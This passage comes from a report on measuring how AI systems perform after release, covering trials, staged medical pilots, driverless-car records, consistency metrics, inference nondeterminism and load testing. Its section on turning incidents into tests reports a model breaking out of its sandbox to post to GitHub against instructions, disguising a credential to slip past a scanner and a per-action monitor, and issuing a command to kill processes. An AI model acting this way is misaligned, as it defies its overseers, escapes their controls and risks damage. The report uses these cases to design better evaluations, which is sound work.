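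The formula assumes that the cases are independent. But the hospital would probably assign the tool to clinicians rather than to single questions, because a nurse who has learned something from the tool will still know it when asking the next question. If each clinician asks 50 questions and results for the same clinician have a correlation of only 0.02, the required number of cases grows by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98.

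### Medical advice with and without a chatbot

In a trial led from the University of Oxford, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 members of the public medical scenarios from a set of ten. They randomly assigned each person to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, which could use any other method, such as a search engine. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide how urgently to seek care.

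When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right level of care no more often than the control group and were worse at naming conditions.

The participants' answers did not reflect most of the medical knowledge the models appeared to have. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs*, which reviews the trial, repeats the original analysis's explanation that participants and models exchanged incomplete information and that participants had difficulty using the models' suggestions. Bean and colleagues also tried simulated patients, but these did not predict the failures.

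The participants were acting out an illness, and someone who really has chest pain may describe it more fully or worry about it more. The models also date from 2024, so the gap may have changed. Even so, the trial is strong evidence against estimating a chatbot's value to patients from its score on complete, well-written cases. It doesn't show whether a tool that asks for missing facts, like the second clinical tool, would do better.

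Even people with medical training may not benefit from a model's help. The same review describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues with 50 physicians. Access to a language model did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning over conventional resources, although the model did well alone.

### Programming with and without AI

METR's 2025 trial tested AI tools on developers' own work instead of invented scenarios. According to *The effect of AI tools on coding*, which quotes the trial's abstract, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects where they had an average of five years' experience. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI use. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

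Tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterwards still believed it had saved 20%, so a company that relied on a staff survey would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

METR (2026) began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks. This time the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. METR thinks it likely that AI now helps these developers more than it did in early 2025, but considers the data very weak evidence of how much more.

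The main problem was that fewer developers were willing to work without AI, and some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One developer avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off.

A trial can underestimate how much time AI saves if developers choose which tasks to submit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand. AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 80% on the other four, or 38% overall. If the developer submits only the first six, the measured saving is 10%. Random assignment can't correct this, because the developer leaves out the other four tasks before assignment.

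More problems arose after assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to tell how long either task took.

METR is considering several new designs. Short, intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules, but they cost more. Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but would make the test less like their ordinary work. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would make developers less selective about which tasks they submit, but even more reluctant to join. It would also detect effects less reliably, for the same reason that assigning whole clinicians does.

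All this gives the hospital a reason to run its randomised trial early. Once nurses depend on the tool, those who benefit most will be the hardest to recruit into a group that has to work without it.

### A staged release in Utah

On 5 October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system writes first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. The system may choose only from pre-approved treatments that patients apply to the skin. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists people the system must block or pass to a human, including minors, pregnant patients and anyone with severe acne. These exclusions limit the cases the system may handle, as an operational design domain does.

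The state's rules and the company's plan, which ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes, divide the release into three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes out. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
2. For up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
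3. After that, a physician reviews a sample of at least 10% each month, plus every case with a reported side effect.

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement between the system and the physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. The company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription in advance.

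The early stages can rule out only fairly common errors. If there are no serious errors in 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and with none in 500 it could be about 0.6%. These rates are easier to accept because Nolla chose to start with acne, which it describes as well understood and low risk. The same record would be poor evidence that a system prescribing blood thinners was safe.

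The 95% threshold is also an imprecise test with so few cases. If the state applied it to 100 independent prescriptions, a system with a long-run agreement rate of 93% would pass about 29% of the time, and one with a rate of 96% would fail about 21% of the time. Nolla puts its rate in earlier cases at just over 96%, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Even if that figure is right, the system could easily miss the threshold by chance.

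Agreement with physicians isn't quite the same as safety. Physicians can prefer different creams when both would work, and a physician can make the same mistake as the system. Utah's pilot with Legion Health, whose AI renews mental-health prescriptions, has stricter thresholds than those for new acne prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. A lower threshold for new prescriptions can make sense even though they carry more risk than renewals, because physicians can reasonably disagree about the best first treatment for acne, whereas a renewal is mostly a yes-or-no decision.

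Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If none had contained a serious error, they would support an upper limit of about 0.03% on the serious error rate, far lower than the first two stages can show. The strength of this evidence depends on who graded the cases and whether the patients in them resemble those who now sign up. The live stages also test parts of the service that old cases can't, such as whether patients take usable photographs and report side effects. But skin treatments for acne often need two or three months to show their full effect, so a four-week stage mainly tests the prescriptions, rather than whether patients get better.

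In the third stage, an error that nobody reports has a 10% chance of being in a 10% sample. If a month had ten such errors, the sample would contain none of them about 35% of the time. A larger sample would help, as would adding cases of the kinds most likely to go wrong.

Utah has already changed the rules of another pilot in a way that shows why the mix of cases matters. Doctronic's AI, which renews prescriptions for chronic conditions, could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total. The state now requires 250 in each group of medications. Under the old rule, a group could have advanced with only five prescriptions in the total, and five clean cases are compatible with an error rate as high as 45%. (The shortcut 3/n doesn't work for such small numbers, so this figure comes from solving (1 − p)⁵ = 0.05.)

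Patients bear the medical risk of the acne pilot. The signed contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), leaves much of the legal risk with Nolla by barring it from disclaiming liability for harm from the system's outputs. The state can relax only its own rules, not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review.

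### What 270 million miles can and can't support

A system that has been in use for years can have a much longer record than Utah's pilot. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has analysed more than 270 million miles of driving in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. It estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 185 crashes for Waymo and 1,026 for human drivers, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance.

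On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) describes the incidents behind the decision. On 5 November, three cars drove into a construction zone. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic. The department called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard" to public safety, and Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides in every city that had them.

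The ban can be justified even if the crash record is accurate, because Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets only. California passengers could not take freeway rides until November 2025, and Waymo had already suspended the service from May until late July after similar incidents.

Adding freeway miles to the total wouldn't solve the problem. If freeways made up 1% of all miles and had ten times the crash rate of other roads, the overall rate would rise by only 9%. A regulator deciding about freeways needs a separate freeway record, just as Utah needed separate counts for each group of medications.

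The record also covers only crashes. According to Waymo, the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries. A car that drives through a closed lane without crashing still adds miles to the total, so it slightly lowers the crash rate. Construction workers are most at risk, and they did not choose to take part in a test.

Waymo also keeps changing its vehicles and software, so many of the miles come from versions no longer in use, as Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, points out in Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Counting only the current version's miles would make the evidence more relevant but leave much less of it. Any long record of an AI system involves this trade-off, and reporting both totals is a reasonable compromise.

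### Turning incidents into tests

Waymo made corrections after the incidents in May, but its cars kept entering construction zones. An organisation that fixes a fault needs to test the fix, and it can build much of that test from the incident itself.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes two incidents with a model that could work alone for long periods. In the first, staff told the model to post its benchmark results only to Slack, the workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions asked for them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its *sandbox*, the isolated environment it ran in, and then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. A ten-minute test would have missed the breach.

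In the second incident, a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential to retrieve other systems' private solutions. The model split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them while its program was running. Each step could look harmless to a monitor that checked one action at a time.

To build a test from the first incident, an evaluator would restore the files and tools to their state before the model looked for a way out. The test would need to keep the conflicting instructions, include a similar weakness in a safe copy of the sandbox, and run for well over an hour. A grader would assess the whole run, because the fault in both incidents lies in the combined effect of the steps. The evaluator should then write variants with other websites and other kinds of barrier, and keep some of them out of training, because otherwise the developer may teach the model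 to avoid only one mistake.

The test also has to run several times. OpenAI found that the model didn't always repeat its misconduct in a replay, partly by chance and partly because the reconstruction was imperfect. If an unfixed model misbehaves in 30% of replays, it will still pass five in a row about 17% of the time. It takes nine clean replays to bring that chance below 5%.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the old situations with a new monitor that looked at whole runs. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions and that all the missed ones were of low severity, but it gives no counts. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to on the machine it was using, and the command did nothing only because it timed out. It would be better to record what such an action would have done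 if it had worked, because rating it by the damage done gives the model credit for luck.

A collection of these tests grows with each incident, but it can't include failures that nobody has seen yet, so the organisation has to keep monitoring. It should also repeat its tests when the system changes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists new tools, training for a specific field and longer context windows among the changes that could justify testing again after release. For the hospital, connecting the drug tool to a new database would be a good reason to retest.

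### Who outside the developer can see the evidence

Outsiders can't check how many incidents OpenAI left out of its own account. Driverless cars make their mistakes in public, and a video of the highway patrol incident spread on social media within days. By contrast, usually only one person sees a chatbot's bad advice, and that person may not know it is bad.

Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that evaluation awareness makes it necessary to give outside evaluators deeper access, including to a model's internal workings. But developers have trade secrets to protect. For training runs, Apollo Research proposes that an independent party examine the sensitive material and publish only its conclusion. The same arrangement could work for live conversations, which also contain users' private information. Everyone else would have to trust the examiner, so it matters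 who chooses and pays them.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it, since a company's own staff know its systems better. That is a good argument for keeping internal teams, but it doesn't help an outsider decide whether to believe those teams.

By September 2026, major AI companies had promised to let outside evaluators see their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results useful. Their usefulness depends heavily on who picks the cases. An auditor who reads 500 conversations chosen by the company learns only about those 500. If the auditor draws 500 at random from all of the month's conversations and finds no serious error, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 0.6% on the month's rate of serious errors. To do this, the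 auditor needs a complete list of conversations to draw from, marking rules fixed in advance and the right to publish a bad result.

Utah's pilots meet some of these conditions. The state publishes its agreements, receives monthly reports and verifies the main figures, and auditors can read the system's decisions with patients' names removed. Other professionals can also object, as 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board did in April 2026 when they signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

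Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system's decisions generally matched physicians' judgement in the pilot's first five months, but the sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the decisions. The state has since started an independent review, which could show whether physicians with no stake in the company reach the same conclusions about the same cases.

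## Measuring stability across runs, inputs and time

A physician who reviews an AI system's prescriptions usually sees one decision per patient. The physician can judge whether that decision was right, but not whether the system would have made the same one a minute later, from a questionnaire with slightly different wording, or after the vendor moved it to new servers. A system can be stable in one of these ways and unstable in another, so each needs its own measurement.

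| What changes | Example for the hospital's drug tool | How to measure the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Two nurses send exactly the same question | Repeat each question and calculate pass^k |
| Wording or tool responses | One nurse writes "potassium" and another "K+", or the drug database times out | Compare results on original and altered versions |
| Serving, meaning the hardware, load, numerical precision and software version | The vendor installs an update overnight | Run a fixed set of questions before and after |
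| Time | Winter brings more questions about antibiotics | Grade a fresh random sample every week |

### The same input, repeated

The customer-service benchmark τ-bench introduced *pass^k*, the probability that a system succeeds on a task in all of k independent attempts. The better-known *pass@k* is the probability of at least one success in k attempts, so it rises as k grows, while *pass^k* falls.

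If a tester runs a task n times and c of the attempts succeed, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no failure. With five successes in six attempts and k = 4, there are 15 possible groups, of which five contain no failure, so the estimate is 33%. The more obvious calculation, (5/6)⁴, gives 48%. It is too high on average, because a lucky set of runs raises it by more than an unlucky set lowers it. The tester then averages the estimates over all tasks. The number of runs must be at least k and should preferably be larger, since with n = k the estimate for each task can only be 0 or 1.

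Suppose a system succeeds 90% of the time on every task. The probability of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. A second system always succeeds on half of its tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest. Its average is also 90%, but its pass^8 is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8⁸ ≈ 58%

A third system might always succeed on nine tasks out of ten and always fail on the tenth, which gives a pass^8 of 90%. A system with an average success rate of 90% can therefore have a pass^8 anywhere from 43% to 90%, depending on how its failures are spread across tasks.

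The first system, which has the same risk of failure on every task, has the lowest figure and is also the hardest to manage. A hospital could find the tasks on which the third system always fails and send them to a pharmacist, but it couldn't do this with the first system, which might fail on any question.

But pass^k measures success on repeated attempts at one task. If eight nurses ask eight different questions, drawn at random from the same mix, each of the three systems has a 43% chance of answering all eight correctly. The average is enough to predict how often a system will fail on a stream of different tasks. The hospital needs pass^k for recurring work, such as a nightly report or a question that every new nurse asks, and should choose k to match how often the work recurs.

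### Easy questions and close variants

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) applied pass^k to questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants, which might change the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of the picture. The researchers ran 18 models six times on every question. Their main score, *family pass^4*, multiplies the pass^4 of the four questions in a family to estimate the chance that all 16 attempts succeed.

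The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their family pass^4 averaged 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family pass^4, at 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on family pass^4.

Small differences in success rate necessarily widen when all 16 attempts must succeed. If Opus had the same 91.2% chance on every attempt, all 16 would succeed only 23% of the time. It scored 63% because its failures were concentrated on some questions. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

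Repetition alone made almost no difference to Astra's score. It answered 97.8% of questions correctly on one try and 97.5% correctly on all four tries. Nearly all of the drop to 92.4% came from also requiring correct answers to the variants. On four unrelated questions, each with a pass^4 of 97.5%, Astra would have scored about 90%, so it was only slightly more consistent within a family than across unrelated questions.

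Kelly and colleagues found the same pattern in each of the 12 best models. Most question families with any failure had failures on only one question, whereas a model that lacked a skill, such as counting, should fail the whole family. Different models often failed the same question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed one variant, which accounted for 78 failed attempts, while the other three variants accounted for 11 in total. A tester who uses only one version of each question could easily miss the one that models fail.

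The scores don't estimate reliability in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. The study also doesn't show that people are more reliable than the best models. People answering the original questions without tools got 90.8% right, but nobody tested them on repeats or variants.

Reliability also depended on settings that a buyer controls. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family pass^4 from 63.1% to 80.5%. On mathematical and rule-following questions it rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, but on questions about images only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Visual perception errors made up 73% of all wrong answers. A buyer who plans to save money with a low setting should therefore test at that setting, and one whose users send photographs shouldn't expect more reasoning to fix errors on images.

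### Rewording, broken tools and the reliability of agents

Agents have more ways to vary, since they can take different actions and spend different amounts on the same task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and car engineering to define 12 metrics in four groups:

- *Consistency*: whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, perform them in the same order and cost the same.
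- *Robustness*: how much of its normal success rate an agent keeps when tools fail, data arrive in a different format or someone rewords the instructions.
- *Predictability*: whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures, plus a score that combines both.
- *Safety*: how often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are.

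The overall reliability score averages the first three groups. Safety stays separate because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1%.

The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, after discarding 24 with errors, and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that browse the web and handle files. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then reworded each task in five ways, changed the names and date formats in the tool interfaces, and injected faults, such as a failed login, with a 20% probability.

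Over 24 months of releases, reliability rose much less than accuracy. The overall reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Recent models broke fewer rules and gave better-calibrated confidence estimates, but agents still often failed some attempts at tasks they could solve. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled failed tools and reformatted data well, but many did worse when a request was reworded.

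Part of the lag could come from the way the researchers measure consistency of outcome. For a task with success rate p, the score is

(2p − 1)²

which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that used to fail a task every time and now solves it in half of its attempts would fall from 1 to 0, although any user would prefer the new version. Its pass^k would rise. (With only five runs, chance also gives an agent that succeeds half the time an average score of 0.2.) The metric is useful for separating consistency from ability, as Rabanser and colleagues intended, but a buyer who mostly cares about avoiding failures should look at pass^k. The flaw can't explain the trouble with rewording, which the researchers measured separately.

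That measurement is the success rate on reworded tasks divided by the success rate on the originals, capped at 1. It can miss changes that cancel out. If rewording makes a model fail ten tasks it had passed and pass ten it had failed, the ratio is still 1, even though 20 results changed. Testers should also count the changed results and compare that count with the number that change when the wording stays the same. If 12 results out of 100 differ between two identical runs and 20 differ after rewording, about eight of the changes are due to the new wording.

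For the hospital, the best rewordings are already in its logs, where different nurses have asked the same question in their own words. Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate theirs, which may not resemble what a hurried nurse would write. The tester should also make the drug database time out occasionally. A good agent will try again or report that it couldn't check, rather than treat the missing response as proof that there is no interaction.

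### Why identical requests can get different answers

Language models normally choose each token partly at random. A setting called *temperature* controls the amount of randomness, and at zero the model always takes the token with the highest score. Even then, the same prompt often gives different outputs, although many testers expect them to be identical.

The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones.

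Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why the order of additions changes. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The software splits long sums differently for different batch sizes, which slightly changes the scores for the next token. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different token. The server would produce the same output if it received exactly the same batch again, but users can't control other people's requests, so the variation looks random to them.

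*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) shows the effect with a single prompt. The small open model Qwen3-8B answered it alone and in four kinds of batch, always taking the top-scoring token. Three of the batches gave the same output as the prompt alone. The fourth, which held eight copies of the prompt, gave a reply that diverged at the 58th token. A test of one prompt cannot measure how often such changes happen.

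*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how much hardware and batch size can affect test scores. It ran four small models at temperature zero in 12 setups, combining two types of chip, two numbers of chips and three batch sizes. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME maths contest had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the setups, but that is only about three questions, because the contest has 30. With the 32-bit format FP32, the standard deviation was zero. On a set of 500 maths problems, the same model's standard deviation with BF16 was about 1 point. Models that wrote short answers also varied less than those that reasoned at length, because an early difference has more time to grow in a long chain of reasoning.

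Yuan and colleagues recommend either several runs with random sampling, reported with error bars, or a single run in FP32. The single run is easier to reproduce, but if the deployed system uses BF16, a test in FP32 measures a slightly different system. For a deployment decision, several runs on the real service are more useful, and some should be at the busiest hour, when the batches are largest.

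The same variation affects AI systems that mark the answers. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that automated grading and regression tests often rely on the false assumption that a fixed prompt gives a fixed output. If a score changes, a tester should have the grader mark the same answers twice before attributing the change to the system under test.

### When the service changes and the model doesn't

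Rounding differences are small and roughly neutral, but faults in the software that runs a model can make its answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three such faults that overlapped in August and September 2025.

The first fault began on 5 August, when the company's routing software sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August sent more requests there, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The second fault occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so that a reply in English could contain a word of Thai. The third came from a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. It sometimes excluded the most probable token, but only with certain batch sizes and configurations.

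Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and partly because the tests were noisy. The routing fault would have been hard to see. If misrouting lowered a request's chance of success by 20 percentage points, a fault affecting 0.8% of requests would lower the average success rate by 0.16 points. Even in the worst hour, the drop would be only 3.2 points.

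The damage was much worse than average for some users, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, their follow-up messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. Consecutive attempts may therefore all share the same fault or all escape it, so they aren't the independent attempts that pass^k assumes. A tester should spread the repeats over different hours and sessions. Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, where this kind of fault can be detected.

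In spring 2026, Claude Code got worse again, this time because of changes to the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three of them:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce long delays. It reversed this on 7 April after users complained.
- On 26 March it released a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive until the company fixed the bug on 10 April.
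- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop from that instruction, and the company removed it on 20 April.

The service that gives developers direct access to the models was unaffected. In the formula B = f(M, S, C), the weights (M) stayed the same and the scaffold (S) changed. A customer who tested the model directly would have found nothing wrong, even while its programmers were getting worse results from the coding tool. Tests that never left a session idle for an hour would also not have detected the idle-session bug.

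Anthropic had tested internally for several weeks before the April instruction and seen no decline, but small drops take a lot of data to detect. By the sample-size formula for randomised trials, distinguishing 80% success from 77% takes about 2,900 tasks per version if each version gets different tasks. Running the same tasks on both versions takes far fewer, because tasks whose results don't change no longer add noise. If 5% of tasks go from success to failure and 2% go the other way, about 600 are enough.

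This is why the hospital should keep a fixed set of questions. It should run them whenever the vendor announces a change, and also on a regular schedule, because some changes are accidents that nobody announces. Some of the questions should stay private, and the hospital should replace them gradually as the work changes.

### Drift over weeks of use

Evaluators can't tell from a fixed set of questions whether users have started asking for different things. They have to grade a fresh random sample of real conversations, and the results can vary more than expected while a single model is in use.

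In their work on deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues compared how much ChatGPT's fault rates varied from week to week while one model was in service with how much they changed from one model to the next. For the typical fault, the week-to-week variation was larger. Above the 75th percentile, the changes between models were larger.

The researchers warn that OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during the deployments. The weekly variation therefore doesn't measure how much a model fluctuates without such changes, and some of it may come from new scaffolds. They also had to exclude GPT-5.4 because its data covered too short a period.

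Chance probably contributes as well. The study's sample for GPT-5.1 averages about 50,000 conversations a week. A fault that occurs ten times in 100,000 replies would appear about five times in such a sample, but it could easily appear three times one week and seven the next. The measured rate would then more than double, even though neither the system nor its users had changed. Averages over a whole deployment use more data, so chance affects them less.

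Even with these reservations, the finding is a good reason to distrust before-and-after comparisons. If a company measures the old model in one week and its replacement in another, the difference may be no larger than the amount the old model varies from week to week. Both models should answer the same week's requests, through shadow running, random assignment or replay.

The hospital can use its two measurements together to find the cause of a change. If the error rate in fresh samples rises while results on the fixed set stay the same, the questions have probably changed. If both get worse, the system is the more likely cause. The hospital could check the first explanation by running some of last month's questions through today's system.

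Small samples limit what a weekly check can reveal. Suppose a pharmacist grades 200 random answers a week and the true error rate is 5%. The standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200), or about 1.5 points, so most weekly results will fall between 2% and 8%. Investigating every time the figure reaches 6% would waste the pharmacist's time. But several weeks in a row at 7% would be good evidence of a real change, so it helps to plot the results over time.

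### When variation is harmless or wanted

A tester who compares outputs word for word will find instability almost everywhere, and most of it won't matter. If the drug tool's answer to one nurse is to avoid potassium until there are recent blood tests, and its answer to another is to get the tests first, the advice is the same. The hospital should decide in advance which differences matter, such as changes in the recommendation, the dose or the urgency.

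An agent's route to an answer can matter even when the answer doesn't change. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent is harder to audit when its sequence of actions varies, but that one able to take several routes may cope better with obstacles. They suggest leaving measures of how consistent those sequences are out of the score when flexibility is valuable. A brainstorming tool that offered the same ideas every time would be consistent but of little use, because its purpose is to provide variety.

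Variation also helps when a reliable check can pick out the good results. An agent that solves each programming task in half of its attempts has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in four tries, so it is very useful if tests can identify a correct program and the extra attempts are affordable. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest gains nothing from trying again. Without a reliable check, the second agent would be the better choice, because its users could learn which tasks to give it.

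How stable a system needs to be also depends on who sees its output before it takes effect. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks can be a good assistant to a programmer who reads its code, but Rabanser and colleagues would consider it unacceptable for work that nobody reviews.

Engineers can eliminate the rounding variation by making the calculations independent of batch size, though this usually reduces speed. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that this shouldn't be the general rule because variability is essential to how these models work. An exactly repeatable system is still very convenient for debugging, because an engineer can reproduce a failure and confirm that a fix removed it.

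Exact repeatability is a poor goal for the hospital, though. A system that always gives the same answer to exactly the same text has a pass^k equal to its single-try accuracy, however large k is. If it answers a nurse's question wrong, it will give the same wrong answer to every nurse who types the question that way, and it may still give a different answer to someone who adds a question mark. Repeating the question word for word would reveal none of this, so the tester has to vary the wording.

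## Measuring efficiency under real workloads

The hospital could make its drug tool more dependable by having the model answer every question three times and comparing the answers. But that would roughly triple the running cost, and nurses might have to wait longer when the ward is busy. To decide whether it is worthwhile, the hospital needs to know what it pays for each usable answer and how long users wait for one. It can't work these out from the figures vendors usually advertise alone, which are the price per token and the speed of one request on an idle machine.

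The cost of a task depends on how many tokens the model uses as well as the price per token. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang et al., 2026) compared agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Claude Sonnet 5 at high reasoning effort generated about 3.5 times as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra at medium effort to reach the same score. Even at a third of Astra's price per token, Sonnet's output would have cost more.

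The speed of an idle machine leaves out the queue. Suppose the hospital runs the tool on its own server, which handles one question at a time and needs 40 seconds for an average one. If questions arrive at random and their lengths vary widely (exponentially, in the textbook version), the average response time is

T = S / (1 − ρ)

where S is the average time the server spends on a question and ρ is the share of the time that it is busy. With 60 questions in the busiest hour, the server is busy two-thirds of the time, and the average response takes two minutes. With 80 questions, it takes six. Real servers process many requests together, so their numbers differ, but delays rise steeply near full capacity in the same way. *GAUSS* (2026), a simulator for planning such services, uses a similar queue to model the stage in which the server reads prompts.

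### Measures of speed

Four measures describe a system under load:

- *Throughput* is the number of requests completed, or tokens generated, per second.
- *Time to first token* is the wait between sending a request and receiving the start of the reply. If a model reasons privately first, testers should count the wait until the user sees something.
- *Tail latency* is the response time that only a small share of requests, such as the slowest 1%, exceed.
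- *Useful throughput*, which engineers often call goodput, is the number of requests per second that the system serves within a time limit.

*Nexus* (2026) describes a system that divides agents' work between the cloud and nearby devices. In one experiment, all 1,280 tasks returned exactly the right output, but only 1,170 did so within the two-second deadline, so useful throughput was about 9% lower than raw throughput.

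Tail latency matters more for agents than for chatbots. If 1% of model calls are very slow, a user who makes one call will rarely notice. An agent that makes 50 calls in a row has a 39% chance of hitting at least one slow call, assuming the delays are independent.

Testers also need to time the whole task, because speeding up one part can slow down the rest. Aggarwal and colleagues built a faster connection between the agent and the desktop, which cut GPT-6 Astra's environment processing time from 12.68 seconds per task to 0.34. But the average task took 99.0 seconds instead of 89.5, because screenshots arrived before programs had finished opening their windows and the agent had to wait and look again.

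### How a load test works

A load test sends requests at a controlled rate and raises the rate until the system can no longer answer in time. The best-known example is the server scenario of MLPerf Inference, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. As *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) describes it, the test works roughly like this:

1. The rules fix the model, the requests and a latency limit. In 2019 the limit was between 15 and 250 milliseconds, depending on the task.
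2. A program sends single requests at random intervals with a chosen average rate. The intervals follow a Poisson process, in which a request is equally likely to arrive at any moment, so some requests bunch together by chance.
3. The program records the response times and checks them against the limit.
4. The tester tries higher rates. The score is the highest average rate at which the system still meets the limit.

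The program has to send requests on schedule even when earlier answers are late. If it waited for each answer before sending the next request, a slow server would receive fewer requests and the queue would never form.

MLPerf also has an offline scenario, in which all requests are available at the start and there is no latency limit. StorageReview gives results from the April 2026 round (v6.0) for one system of 288 NVIDIA chips running the model DeepSeek-R1. The system generated 2,494,310 tokens per second offline and 1,555,110 in the server scenario. A company that planned a live service from the offline figure would have 38% less capacity than it expected.

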